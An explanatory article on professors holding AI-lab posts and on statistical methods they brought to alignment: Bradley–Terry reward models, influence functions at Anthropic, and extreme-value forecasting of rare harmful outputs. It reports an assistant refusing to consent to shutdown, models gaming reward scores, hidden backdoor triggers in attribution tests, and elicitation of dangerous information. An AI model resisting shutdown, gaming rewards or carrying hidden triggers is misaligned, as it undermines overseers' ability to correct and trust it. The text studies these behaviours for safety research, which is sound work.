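# Professors with posts at AI labs and the transfer of statistics, economics and game theory into alignment

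## Joint posts, alignment and what counts as a transfer of theory

A joint appointment, or dual post, is a university position that someone holds alongside a paid or formal role at a company. Anca Dragan, for example, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend.

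Professors of statistics, economics and computer science with such posts, or their co-authors, have brought several older theories to alignment. These theories concern the data behind a fitted model, the largest values in a sample, voting, games, and contracts that cannot cover every situation. A transfer of theory takes place when a result or method from an established discipline changes how people state, measure or solve an alignment problem.

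### The kinds of joint appointment

Joint posts are rare across science as a whole but common in some computer science departments. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a count by Hottenrott and colleagues across 22 million scientific articles. In any discipline, at most 4.6% of authors who listed more than one affiliation combined a university with a company. At the University of Washington's school of computer science, 19 of 75 tenure-track professors held joint posts in January 2024, according to *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) from UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies. The first figure counts bylines and the second counts jobs, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

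The lightest arrangement is advising or consulting. Universities have long let professors work outside for about a day a week, and George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* allows that much on average. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* caps most such work at 39 days a year for professors on academic-year contracts and 48 for those on full-year ones. The cap does not apply in summer to academic-year professors who draw no extra university pay, so a statistician could in principle spend the whole summer at a lab without using any of the allowance. The university continues to pay the full salary, and the company may pay a fee as well. The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) treats professional advice as outside consulting even when it is unpaid.

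Some advisers sit on bodies with formal powers. In October 2026 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and stayed on the Harvard faculty. The trust can appoint a majority of the company's board (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). Such a seat brings influence over a company's decisions but need not involve research.

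Part-time staff sign an employment contract and divide their week between the university and the company. The Computing Research Association (2025) gives 80/20 and 50/50 as examples of the split, and lists higher pay among the attractions for professors. Morrisett, Patel and colleagues (2019) report in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* that professors used to give companies a day a week plus the summer, but that by 2019 many spent half the week at a company and some spent four days in five there, often with no end date. They relied on interviews and acknowledged that they had no detailed measures of the trend. They also heard of professors who signed employee contracts while giving the company only one day a week. The contract may matter more than the number of days, since it usually brings duties of confidentiality and gives the employer a claim on inventions.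 At Washington, after two years under the ordinary leave rules, professors can give a company a third of their time indefinitely, or half for up to four years, after which they must cut back to a third or resign half of the faculty position.

A professor on leave works for the company full time, normally on its payroll, and keeps the right to return to the university. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on academic leave in March 2026, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language digest of reporting by The Information. In the same article, Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicts that most colleagues who join AI labs on leave will stay there instead of returning to their universities.

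Visiting researchers come for a shorter stay, often a summer or a sabbatical, and the university may keep paying them. Formal schemes seem uncommon. UIDP's *Faculty Sabbaticals in Industry* (2023), a one-week poll of company members, drew 28 responses, and 11% of respondents (about three companies) reported a dedicated summer programme. *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (Hall, Jain and Sarkar, 2025) describes another arrangement, the deferred hire, in which a new professor spends a year at a company before starting the university job.

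The lab can also be the main employer. An adjunct professor may work full time at a lab for a salary and hold a university title for teaching or supervising students, usually for little or no pay. Papers list both affiliations under the name, so readers can't tell from the first page whether someone is an adjunct or a half-time professor. Some of the best-known recent moves may not be joint appointments. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced a job in OpenAI's safety division in July 2026, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. This is a joint post only if Tsimerman keeps the position in Toronto.

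Control over publication depends more on the contract than on the hours worked. UIDP (2020) lists the ability to publish and rights over data among the points that a joint-employment agreement must settle, along with pay, tenure and performance reviews. A consultant can normally publish university research freely but must keep the company's confidential information secret. An employee, whether part-time or on leave, normally needs the company's clearance to publish work on its models. *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), which advises AI academics who cannot match companies' computing power, warns that those who join forces with a company cannot always publish what they produce together. Morrisett and colleagues describe several arrangements. The company may get an automatic royalty-free licence to the professor's university work, the professor may keep the company's projects separate from other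 work, or both sides may agree to put everything in the public domain. Rules on outside work do little to settle these questions. The University of California policy, for example, covers only conflicts of commitment, meaning competing claims on a professor's time. Other rules cover conflicts of interest, which, like the narrowing of research, are a common objection to dual posts.

### What alignment work consists of

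In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates the technical level of the alignment problem from other aspects he considers just as crucial. Most of the borrowed theory has gone into the technical level, where much of the daily work starts from a single training method.

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any text plausibly. That is not the same as answering a question well, or declining to help with a crime. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, closes part of the gap, and it usually goes like this:

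1. Developers train the model to imitate a set of good answers that people have written.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
3. Developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and gives out a number, which should be higher for answers that people are likelier to prefer.
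4. The language model answers a fresh batch of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

In symbols, the last step looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, and E is the average over requests and answers. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, training tends to drift towards strange texts that score well but that no person would choose. Labs have since added other signals, such as comparisons by AI models and automatic checks on code and mathematics, but the learned score of human preference remains the standard case.

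People supply choices, and training needs numbers. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The chance would be about 88% if A scored 3, and 50% if the scores were equal. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

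This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a score means nothing by itself and zero is not a special value. The formula also puts all answers on one line from worse to better, so it cannot represent a group in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. It also gives the same result whether everybody chooses A 73% of the time or 73% of people always choose A and the rest never do. This hardly matters for a taste test of two biscuits, but it might for a model that answers political questions.

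Before a lab releases a trained model, its staff and outside testers run the model on collections of test requests, try to provoke bad behaviour, and check whether it can do dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks. Many of the results are frequencies, such as the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but a billion requests after release would produce about a thousand such failures.

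RLHF and much of evaluation assume that somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. That is reasonable for a summary of a short article, but a person judging a program of ten thousand lines may reward whatever looks right. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided. The supervisor can break the task into pieces small enough to inspect, have a second model point out flaws, or have two models argue for opposite answers before a judge.

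Two models that argue in this way are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances, because an opponent could exploit any habit. Designers care about equilibria because a good enough training process should push the players towards one, and they would like the equilibrium strategy to be honest argument.

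### How to tell whether a transfer took place

The Bradley–Terry model is a useful standard for judging whether a theory has transferred, because it clearly moved from a statistics journal into the training of commercial AI systems. Merely citing an economist in a paper about AI does not transfer any economics.

Assessing a transfer of theory starts with identifying the borrowed result, which should be a specific, named theorem, estimator or algorithm. For Bradley–Terry, it is a formula and a procedure for fitting it. The result also depends on assumptions, and part of the question is whether they still hold in the new setting. Bradley–Terry, for example, assumes that options can be placed on a single scale from worse to better.

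The next question is what the result changed. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind fitted the formula to people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and computer games, which let them train behaviour for which nobody had written a scoring rule. This turned what had looked like a programming problem into an estimation problem. Many papers only redescribe a known difficulty in another discipline's vocabulary, without changing what researchers do.

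It is harder to find out whether a lab used the result or only published it. Use means that the result entered the training or testing of a model the lab released, or a decision about releasing one. The Bradley–Terry model easily meets this criterion. Publication by lab employees is weak evidence of use, since labs publish many results they never adopt. A lab's silence is also weak evidence that it did not use a result, because labs do not describe all their methods.

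The lab post's own contribution should be assessed separately. The post might provide access to unreleased models or computing power. Morrisett and colleagues estimated that a single training run of Google's BERT, then a leading language model, cost tens of thousands of dollars in rented computing, and judged that few if any professors could work at that scale without a company. Frontier models cost far more to train. A post might also introduce a professor to new problems. According to the same interviews, companies often face technical difficulties that professors have never heard of, and a theorist who learns of one may already know the tool for it.

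No experiment can show whether the work could have happened without the post. A study of 7,773 European researchers found that joint appointments failed to raise collaboration between universities and industry, and that jointly employed researchers were less likely to work with partners outside academia, according to Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments ‘fail to improve’ collaboration with industry* (2018). This gives some reason not to assume an answer, but the study measured collaboration rather than the use of a theory, and its data predate the present AI industry. The work itself provides better evidence. Researchers don't need computing power to write a proof, or a job at a lab to experiment on models that anyone can download. At a Computing Research Association meeting in 2025, the computer scientist James Allan recommended studies on smaller models to academics without industry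 access. If outsiders reached a similar result at about the same time, the post probably mattered little to the idea, though it may have mattered a great deal to whether a lab took it up.

All these questions are easier to answer for a technique than for a way of framing a problem. Bradley–Terry is a technique, so developers can train one reward model with it and another without it, and compare the two. Goodhart's law is a framing. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. AI researchers now use the name for what happens when a language model learns to produce outputs that its reward model scores highly but people no longer like. The law helped them see the pattern, but they had to measure how soon the breakdown comes and how bad it gets.

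A framing can still matter more than a technique, since it affects which experiments people think of running. But its influence is harder to trace, and people can easily credit it for things that engineers would have noticed anyway. The fair test is whether somebody built, measured or prohibited something because of the framing.

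## Influence functions at the University of Toronto and Anthropic

Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has brought influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, to alignment. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. If a language model gives a disturbing answer, the estimates might identify the training texts that led to it. Researchers can check these estimates by retraining a model, and the results so far are mixed.

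Grosse first worked at Anthropic as a visiting researcher. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) described the project as a collaboration with two of his students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, who were also working at the company. He has since joined the staff. His University of Toronto page still lists him as an associate professor, and also as a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on training data attribution (methods that trace a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from). Grosse also co-wrote Anthropic's work on forecasting rare failures, and he and Anil had earlier studied prover-verifier games, in which one model has to convince another.

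### The formula and a small example

Statisticians have long worried that a single odd observation might distort their results. They can check by deleting the observation and fitting the model again. In a 1974 paper on robust statistics (the study of methods that tolerate bad data), Frank Hampel used calculus to avoid the refitting. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied the idea to neural networks in 2017 and used it, among other things, to find mislabelled training examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same derivation.

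Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss J(θ) over N examples as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits an example z. Now add an extra example z with a small weight ε. The best parameters become

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ*/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. The second term leaves only ∇L(z, θ*). Rearranging gives

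dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the new example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is far in directions that the other data barely constrain and very little in directions where the loss rises steeply. Adding one copy of z to N examples corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N.

If ten numbers have a mean of 5 and the loss for each number z is ½(z − θ)², the best θ is their mean. For a new number, 15, the gradient of the loss at θ = 5 is 5 − 15 = −10 and the Hessian is 1, so dθ*/dε is 10. With ε = 1/10, the formula predicts that adding 15 will raise the mean by 1.0. The eleven numbers actually add up to 65, so their mean is about 5.91, a rise of 0.91. The formula overestimates the rise because it is a linear approximation at ε = 0, while the true mean rises more slowly as the new number's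 weight grows. With a thousand original numbers, the predicted rise would be 0.01 and the actual rise about 0.00999.

For a language model, a shift in billions of parameters means little by itself. Researchers therefore choose some quantity f that they can measure, such as the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt, and apply the chain rule:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

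A large positive value means that another copy of z would make the answer more likely.

The derivation assumes that the parameters have one best setting and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for an average, but a large neural network normally has many equally good settings, and developers stop training before reaching any of them, partly to save money. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Several teams found that the formula was poor at predicting the effects of retraining neural networks, and in 2022 Bae, Grosse and three colleagues traced most of the error to the failure of these assumptions.

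They also proposed a different target for the formula, which is the result of starting from the trained model and lowering its loss on the new example while penalising any change in its parameters or in its outputs on the other data. A modified formula approximates this result by replacing H with G + λI, where G is a matrix related to the Hessian that has no negative curvature and λ is a small positive number that ensures that the sum can be inverted.

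The modified formula fixes the mathematical problem by estimating something different, the effect of a small nudge to the finished model. A safety researcher usually wants to know how the model would have turned out without certain documents. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how well the first approximates the second, and they expected the method to miss any sudden reorganisation of a network during training.

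### Making it work on a large model

A model with D parameters has a Hessian with D rows and D columns. For 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is too large to store or invert. Earlier researchers had avoided constructing the matrix by using an iterative procedure called LiSSA. It could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and they had to run it again for every answer they wanted to explain. Before 2023, nobody had applied influence functions to models with more than about 300 million parameters.

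Grosse already had a suitable tool in Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, which he and James Martens had devised in 2015 to speed up the training of neural networks. K-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent, so the huge matrix breaks up into one block per layer. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the error signals passed back from the layer's output. Each block is then the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, in which every entry of one multiplies a full copy of the other. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total.

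EK-FAC, an improved version of K-FAC that Thomas George and colleagues published in 2018, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures how strongly the loss curves along each one. Researchers fit it once per model, and each new query then needs only some matrix multiplications.

The independence assumptions are crude, and Grosse recalled that the team first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline. They compared it with LiSSA on several small datasets and on a language model of 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate and, over several queries, orders of magnitude faster. Both did clearly better than simply comparing gradients without the Hessian. But the team measured accuracy as agreement with the modified target, since retraining a language model without each example in turn would have taken far too much computation.

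Searching the training data was a separate problem. Computing a gradient for every training text costs about as much as the original training, which the team put at millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat that for each query. They first used a keyword method to pick 10,000 candidate texts that shared words with the query. This took little compute, but it missed the texts they most wanted to find, those that influence an answer without sharing its vocabulary.

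So the researchers searched random, unfiltered training data, processing queries in batches. A training text's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so they could compute it once and use it for many queries, as long as all the query gradients fit in memory. Compressing the query gradients, with almost no loss of accuracy, let them handle about 50 at a time. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million sequences would find ten as influential as the top ten from the keyword search. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). This was only a fraction of the training data, and they thought they had probably missed some more influential texts.

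### What the 2023 study found

The team studied four Anthropic research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one of their queries, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed "living and learning". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing", but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top text was a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer Hal talks with its crew before a departure, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

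Other queries showed the same pattern. For a school arithmetic problem about hair clips, the most influential texts for the smallest model only repeated the word "clips", while those for the 52-billion-parameter model included worked solutions to similar problems. When the team replaced the variable names in a binary search program with single letters to disguise it, one of the top texts for the largest model was an ordinary binary search in another programming language. The team also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. The English texts that had most influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest, according to Grosse, they influenced the translations as strongly as the original.

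These examples are striking, but the team was somewhat selective in choosing them. It set aside texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and the team did not know whether their influence was real or an error of the algorithm. In a few cases it showed the second or third most influential text instead of the first. The scores also covered only some of the network's parameters, leaving out its attention layers.

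In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but no single sequence had much influence. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the answer by about 2.7. None of the eight queries the team plotted for the largest model had a sequence that strong, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The team concluded that the models had learned these answers from many sequences and were not reciting a few.

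Grosse and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating characters and descriptions in the training data, and they saw no sign of sophisticated planning. That seems a reasonable reading, but it only partly explains the shutdown example. The assistant in that exchange was a larger model that had been through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had not been fine-tuned. The scores can help explain how a model could produce such an answer, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

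The finding that has held up best concerns word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the team noticed that the influential texts always mentioned the office before George Washington. This could have reflected the usual order in English, so they invented a first president of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of made-up training sentences. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the office came before the name. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, to no more than that of the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone, so stating his relationship to the office added nothing.

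The team had not retrained any model to check this. Owain Evans and colleagues then ran a similar experiment by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts. When they tested the model on the reverse order, the right answer was no more probable than chance, an effect they named the reversal curse. Influence functions had correctly pointed to a general weakness of language models at the time, which is better evidence for the method than any number of plausible-looking texts. But this is only one case, and the prediction concerned a whole class of sentences, not which of millions of documents caused a particular answer.

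Much of the method came from Toronto. Anthropic supplied models 170 times larger than any others had studied with influence functions, the text used to train them, and the engineer Nelson Elhage, who built the infrastructure. A professor without a post at Anthropic could have devised the same approximation but would have struggled to try it at that scale.

### Whether the method finds the right examples

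The sharpest criticism came from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) at Singapore Management University. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they fine-tuned two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets in which they knew which examples ought to matter. In the first test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones and checked whether each method could trace a harmful answer back to the harmful examples. In other tests, each method had to match an answer to training examples of the same type, or to examples containing the same hidden trigger phrase.

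They tried three influence methods: LiSSA, an approximation called DataInf that takes less compute, and a version with no Hessian. They compared these with representation similarity, which finds training examples that produce similar internal activity in the model. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind in Llama 2.

| Test | Three influence methods | Representation similarity |
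|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 25% of the data | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion in a sentence | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Type of grammatical change | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One hidden trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Five hidden triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

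The third row is the most damaging to the influence methods. It covers the situation closest to practice, where harmful examples are scarce, and the methods did no better than a random pick, which would have been right 8% of the time. They did slightly better on Mistral, at 10% to 21%, but there too representation similarity reached 96%.

Li and colleagues gave three reasons: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and the size of a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. The last objection would remain even if someone computed the formula exactly.

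The tests of emotion, grammar and arithmetic may favour similarity methods, because they rest on the assumption that the most influential example belongs to the same class as the answer. This objection does not apply to the harmful examples, because Li and colleagues showed that these caused the behaviour. Llama 2 complied with about 91% of harmful requests after training on the harmful examples, and with under 1% after training on harmless data.

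Another reply is that they didn't test EK-FAC, and that they trained only a small set of added weights and not the whole model. This is fair, but EK-FAC had only matched LiSSA's accuracy in 2023, so there is little reason to expect that it would have done much better. Results with EK-FAC have also been modest. Ruis and colleagues applied it in 2025 to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their study, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Also in 2025, Chang and colleagues found that a related method, TrackStar, was worse than ordinary keyword search at retrieving texts that state a given fact. However, a text can shape what a model learns about a person without stating the fact in question, so retrieving such texts may not be the right test.

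Sindlinger and colleagues, at the IT University of Copenhagen, designed an experiment to avoid this difficulty. They chose a fact or a grammatical pattern, such as the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars". They then trained one model on all the training data and another on the same data without the texts that contained the fact or pattern. If only the first model learned it, that model must have learned it from the removed texts. The researchers could then test whether influence functions ranked those texts highly.

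On average the influential texts were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. How often they did varied with the kind of property, the size of the model and the method. This result is better than the one Li and colleagues obtained, and it is probably the fairest summary of the evidence so far. The models were about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If larger models generalise more abstractly, they could give better or worse results.

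Other recent work has tested the rankings by changing the training data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that did not directly contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even for small models. By contrast, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering training data. It compares deleting influential examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their answers.

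The estimates can be correct even if deletion has weak effects. If a model learns the same thing from a thousand documents, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and the 2023 study suggests that such redundancy is normal. But a correct list of a thousand minor causes may not be much help to a developer who wants to remove a behaviour.

### Successors and present use

Some newer methods keep the formula but change what it measures. *Concept Influence* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, changes only f, replacing the probability of a specific answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. The change matters because the standard version may pick up texts that share an answer's topic, length or style rather than the bad trait it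 shows.

The same researchers showed that some much simpler techniques, such as ranking texts by how strongly they activate a probe, approximate this version of the formula. According to FAR.AI's account of *Concept Influence*, these techniques run more than 20 times faster with competitive results. FAR.AI notes on its page for *Louis Jaburi*, one of the researchers, that the techniques get worse when the data differ greatly from the data used to set them up.

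A second group of methods follows the path of training step by step instead of assuming that it ended at an optimum. Bae, Grosse and two colleagues published one in 2024. These methods come closer to answering the original question of what would happen without a given training example, but Sindlinger and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they are hard to apply to many queries at once. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines the errors these methods make.

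IF-Guide, a 2025 detoxification method, uses influence scores to estimate which tokens in the training data contribute to toxic output, then suppresses their effect during training. This extends the use of influence functions from explaining a model's behaviour to changing it.

But a developer with that aim may not need influence functions. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to find the training examples behind a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had begun to comply with requests it used to refuse. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that comparisons of internal activity, which take less compute, are a serious alternative to influence functions, at least for fine-tuning data. The field has not settled on a method, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer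 and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the task "a fundamental open problem".

Influence functions are now used mainly for research. Open-source software such as Bergson and *dattri-LLM* (2026) has made attribution available to people outside the labs, and Sindlinger and colleagues ran their whole comparison with Bergson. Grosse supervises projects through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Roger Grosse* page, the projects are meant to improve the methods and apply them to problems such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

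That is closer to the original purpose than the 2023 study was. Anthropic was already more interested in extending the method to fine-tuning when it summarized that study in *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). Grosse's reason, given in his talk, was that if a language model ever starts scheming against people, the likely cause is some unintended effect of the fine-tuning objective.

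No frontier lab seems to have reported using influence functions in production. The 2023 study used research models separate from those behind Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant. In the list of articles on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* up to July 2026, influence functions appear only in the two entries from August 2023. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 does not include them in its list of recurring methods for investigating the model's behaviour. The listed methods examine the model's internal activity or sample its text in unusual ways. Anthropic may well use influence functions internally, since it employs Grosse to work on data attribution, but it has not described a decision that depended on them.

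## Extreme value theory and the forecasting of rare model failures

Roger Grosse also worked at Anthropic on predicting the rare failures that pre-release tests are too small to catch. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a test might use thousands of examples, while a released model might process billions of queries a day. A thousand test queries without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

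Engineers face a similar problem when they have fifty years of river levels and need a dyke that will hold against a flood expected once in a thousand years. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, lets them extrapolate from the highest levels on record. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to language models.

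### From yes-or-no tests to a straight line

Unlike a river, which has a level every day, a test query normally yields only a yes or a no. Jones and colleagues replaced this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. It is rarely exactly zero, because language models choose their words partly at random. A query that produces 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer has an elicitation probability of about 0.0001, but a tester who tried it once would almost certainly record it as safe.

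Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The worst of n queries will usually lie somewhere near Q(n). A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) has to come from extrapolation. For that, the researchers needed a scale on which the highest values form a straight line. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

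ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so every point on an extended line converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take the largest value in each of many big samples and rescale these maxima suitably. If their distribution settles down at all, it must settle into one of three types, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the chance of exceeding x is

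S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

When x is large, ε is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is then almost exactly ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

which is a straight line in x. Individual scores have approximately the same kind of tail if their maxima follow a Gumbel distribution.

The theorem does not guarantee that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argued by analogy that they do. A model's loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation for training, and drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like running an optimiser for longer. Even a Gumbel-type tail can curve noticeably over the range that matters, as the normal distribution's tail does. The support for the straight line therefore comes mainly from experiments.

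The procedure, which they called the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query and convert it into a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest marks roughly the one-in-1,000 level and the tenth highest the one-in-100 level.
3. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by ordinary least squares.
4. For n queries in use, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

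Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.000001, and the top 0.1% at least 0.0001. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| One query in | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 |
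| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score, which shrinks −log p by a third. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Fitting a straight line to log p would have given a probability of 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 100 at a million. The forecast is quite sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.27%, about a sixth as large.

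The same line also forecasts the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour. The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

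### What the 2025 study found

Most of the experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse such requests. It wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. They measured each query's elicitation probability in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both (the models before fine-tuning). Then they drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the actual value.

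As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. The baseline extrapolates from the bulk of the queries instead of the top ten. Extreme value theory alone gives no reason to prefer either method, because the normal distribution is also of the Gumbel type. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

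| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query for harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt for a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that 72% and the error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points. In its announcement, Anthropic quoted a better figure, 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts from 900 queries to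 90,000.

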